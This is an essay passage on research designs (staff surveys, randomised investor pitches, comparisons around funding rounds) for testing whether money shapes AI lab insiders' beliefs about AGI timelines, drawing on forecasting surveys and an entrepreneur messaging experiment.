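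A researcher needs tests that the companies don't control. OpenAI paid to develop the FrontierMath test and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Sarma and colleagues report that the mathematicians who contributed to the test learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a new model's results. Meta entered a specially tuned version of one of its models in a public ranking and released a different version.

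Even honest reports from insiders aren't a substitute. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which experienced programmers worked with and without AI tools from early 2025. The tools made them 19% slower, but they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. They presumably had no shares in the labs and no investors to impress. Today's tools are much better, so the result is weak evidence of how fast Anthropic's engineers work now, but it shows that people can sincerely misjudge how much AI is helping them.

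Scoring a leader's forecasts measures their accuracy but doesn't show whether the leader believed them, since a pretender can be right by luck and a sincere person can be badly wrong. Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict, as Moore's law may have done. Scores are evidence of money's influence only if the errors vary with fundraising. If a leader's forecasts were too early by one year when the company wasn't raising money and by three years before funding rounds, the difference would be hard to explain without the funding.

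### Surveying staff with and without shares

Thousands of people work at the labs, so a survey of them could have a far larger sample than any study of chief executives. Employees would anonymously answer a few precise questions about when AI will be able to do particular things. The researcher would then compare the answers of people who do similar work and have similar experience but own different amounts of the company.

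Staff might repeat the company's view if they feared a manager could identify them. A discussion of the forum post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* mentions the common remedy of asking people what others think. An engineer who won't admit to doubting the company's timeline may be willing to say that 40% of her colleagues doubt it. Researchers could also pay staff for accurate answers to questions that will resolve within a year.

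Nobody has published a survey like this, but several have compared industry with academia:

- LEAP's panel includes both. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between people in industry, computer scientists, economists and policy experts.
- *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compares employees of AI companies with academic economists, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median person in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and economic growth of 2.5% a year, a little above the usual official forecasts of around 2%.
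- Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI professionals about how soon they would like someone to build AGI. Fewer than 20 worked in industry, and their answers varied more than those of safety researchers, who mostly chose "eventually, but not soon".

These results count against the idea that working in the industry is enough to produce extreme forecasts. The employees' 2.5% is particularly striking, since some of them presumably own shares that would soar if AI transformed the economy. But "industry" includes many companies that will never build a frontier model, and the median can hide a minority with extreme forecasts. As with interest rates, people can also expect AGI soon without expecting fast growth soon.

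An older survey shows why a simple comparison between industry and academia would mislead. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports answers from the early 2010s, when almost nobody was getting rich from AGI. The median year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040 among people who attended AGI conferences and 2050 among the most cited AI researchers. The ten-year difference came from who goes to such conferences. The two groups' averages, however, were almost identical, at 2073 and 2072, because a few people in each gave very distant dates. If people at frontier labs today also expect AGI ten years sooner than academics, their company shares need not be the reason.

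The staff survey has the same main flaw. People who expect AGI are more likely to accept a job at a lab, and more likely to take shares instead of salary when they have the choice. Almost everyone at the labs owns some shares, so the group without any would be mostly contractors and new hires, who know less about the models. A company would also have to allow the survey, and would have little to gain from the result.

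### Randomising the pitch

The capital explanation requires talk of AGI to bring in money, and an experiment could test whether it does. A researcher would write four versions of a pitch for an AI start-up, all with the same team, product and sales figures. One would promise AGI, another would promise profits, a third would warn that the technology might be catastrophic, and a plain version would serve as the control. Each investor would receive one version at random, and the researcher would compare how many investors asked for a meeting and how much they were willing to invest under each version. The third version would test the critics' claim that warnings of catastrophe sell shares.

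The nearest existing experiment concerns entrepreneurs. Guzman, Oh and Sen (2020), in *What Motivates Innovative Entrepreneurs?*, worked with a Massachusetts Institute of Technology competition for start-ups that use technology to create economic opportunity. They randomly sent more than 14,000 entrepreneurs one of three messages, which emphasised either the difference they could make in the world, the prize money of more than $1.6 million, or only the technology.

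Men clicked on links 54.5% more often after the money message than after the social one, and women clicked 31.4% less often. People in more altruistic places also favoured the social message. The pattern held for an application that took at least two hours to complete. Among 802 chief executives who had registered but not yet applied, the money message raised a man's odds of completing it by 96.5% compared with the social message, and lowered a woman's by 24.3%.

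Guzman and colleagues considered whether the women were responding strategically to look like a good fit for a competition with a social purpose. They think this unlikely because the same pattern appeared in clicks that the entrepreneurs thought were private. A study of AI pitches should also measure clicks that investors think are private. An investor who tells an interviewer that she backed a lab for its mission may want to sound high-minded, but she has no such reason to open one attachment over another when she thinks nobody will know.

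Their results also show how an average can mislead. If investors were as divided as these entrepreneurs, the AGI version might attract some and repel as many others, so the average effect would be close to zero. A founder needs only a few investors to say yes, so a pitch that strongly attracts 5% of them and does not interest the rest could be the best one available. The researcher would have to look at which investors responded strongly, as Guzman and colleagues did with entrepreneurs, and say in advance which groups she would compare.

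The main flaw of this experiment is that it needs far more investors than there are people able to fund a frontier lab. Suppose 5% of investors normally ask for a meeting and the promise of AGI raises this to 7%. The experiment would need about 2,200 investors for each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That many people may invest in young companies, but only a few dozen can put billions into a frontier lab, and they spend weeks checking its accounts. Researchers could therefore learn about companies like OpenAI in 2019, but very little about Anthropic in 2026. It is also wrong, and possibly illegal, to offer investors shares in a company that doesn't exist. A researcher could instead tell them that the descriptions are invented and use their ratings to introduce them to real start-ups, which would give them a reason to answer honestly.

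Even a perfect experiment would test only whether talk of AGI raises money, not whether the founders mean it.

### What only a change in funding can show

If these studies found that lab leaders tell everyone the same thing, don't shorten their forecasts before funding rounds, keep their shares and plan their lives around AGI, we could be fairly sure that they aren't pretending. But people who believe in AGI because they profit from believing in it would produce the same results. They would tell their children what they tell their investors, pass a lie detector test and put their own savings into the company. No number of sincerity tests can separate them from people who reached the same view with nothing at stake, because both groups are equally likely to pass each test.

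To learn how money affects belief, a researcher has to find cases where the money changed and the evidence about AI didn't. Comparing a lab in 2019 with the same lab in 2026 wouldn't isolate the effect of money, because the models also improved enormously in those years.

Hiring dates might provide such a case. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and at $965 billion in May. If the company priced new employees' shares at the latest valuation, someone hired just before the May round with $1 million of shares would have held roughly $2.5 million a few weeks later. Someone hired just after it with the same grant would still have had $1 million. Both would have joined at about the same time and worked with the same models. If the earlier group went on to expect AGI sooner than the later group, the money would be the most likely explanation.

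The comparison wouldn't be perfect. A much higher valuation might attract different applicants, so the researcher should compare people who accepted their offers before anyone knew about the round. Richer employees might also leave sooner, and those who stayed would tend to be the ones convinced about AGI. Still, this is a much fairer test than comparing employees with professors.

Nearly all changes in funding so far have been increases, and a belief that grew with funding may not shrink when funding falls. A slump caused by something unrelated to AI, such as a sharp rise in interest rates, would be more informative. If funding fell sharply while models kept improving and people at the labs began to doubt that AGI was near, money must have been supporting their belief. If they stayed just as convinced, that would be evidence against the reinforcement account, at least for people who already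 believe.

None of these methods works for the founders. Anthropic has seven and DeepSeek has one, and statistical methods can't do much with so few people, each with a different history. Liang's stated aim and Legg's forecast hardly changed when outside money arrived, but both men had already committed themselves publicly, and we can't know what either would believe now without that money.
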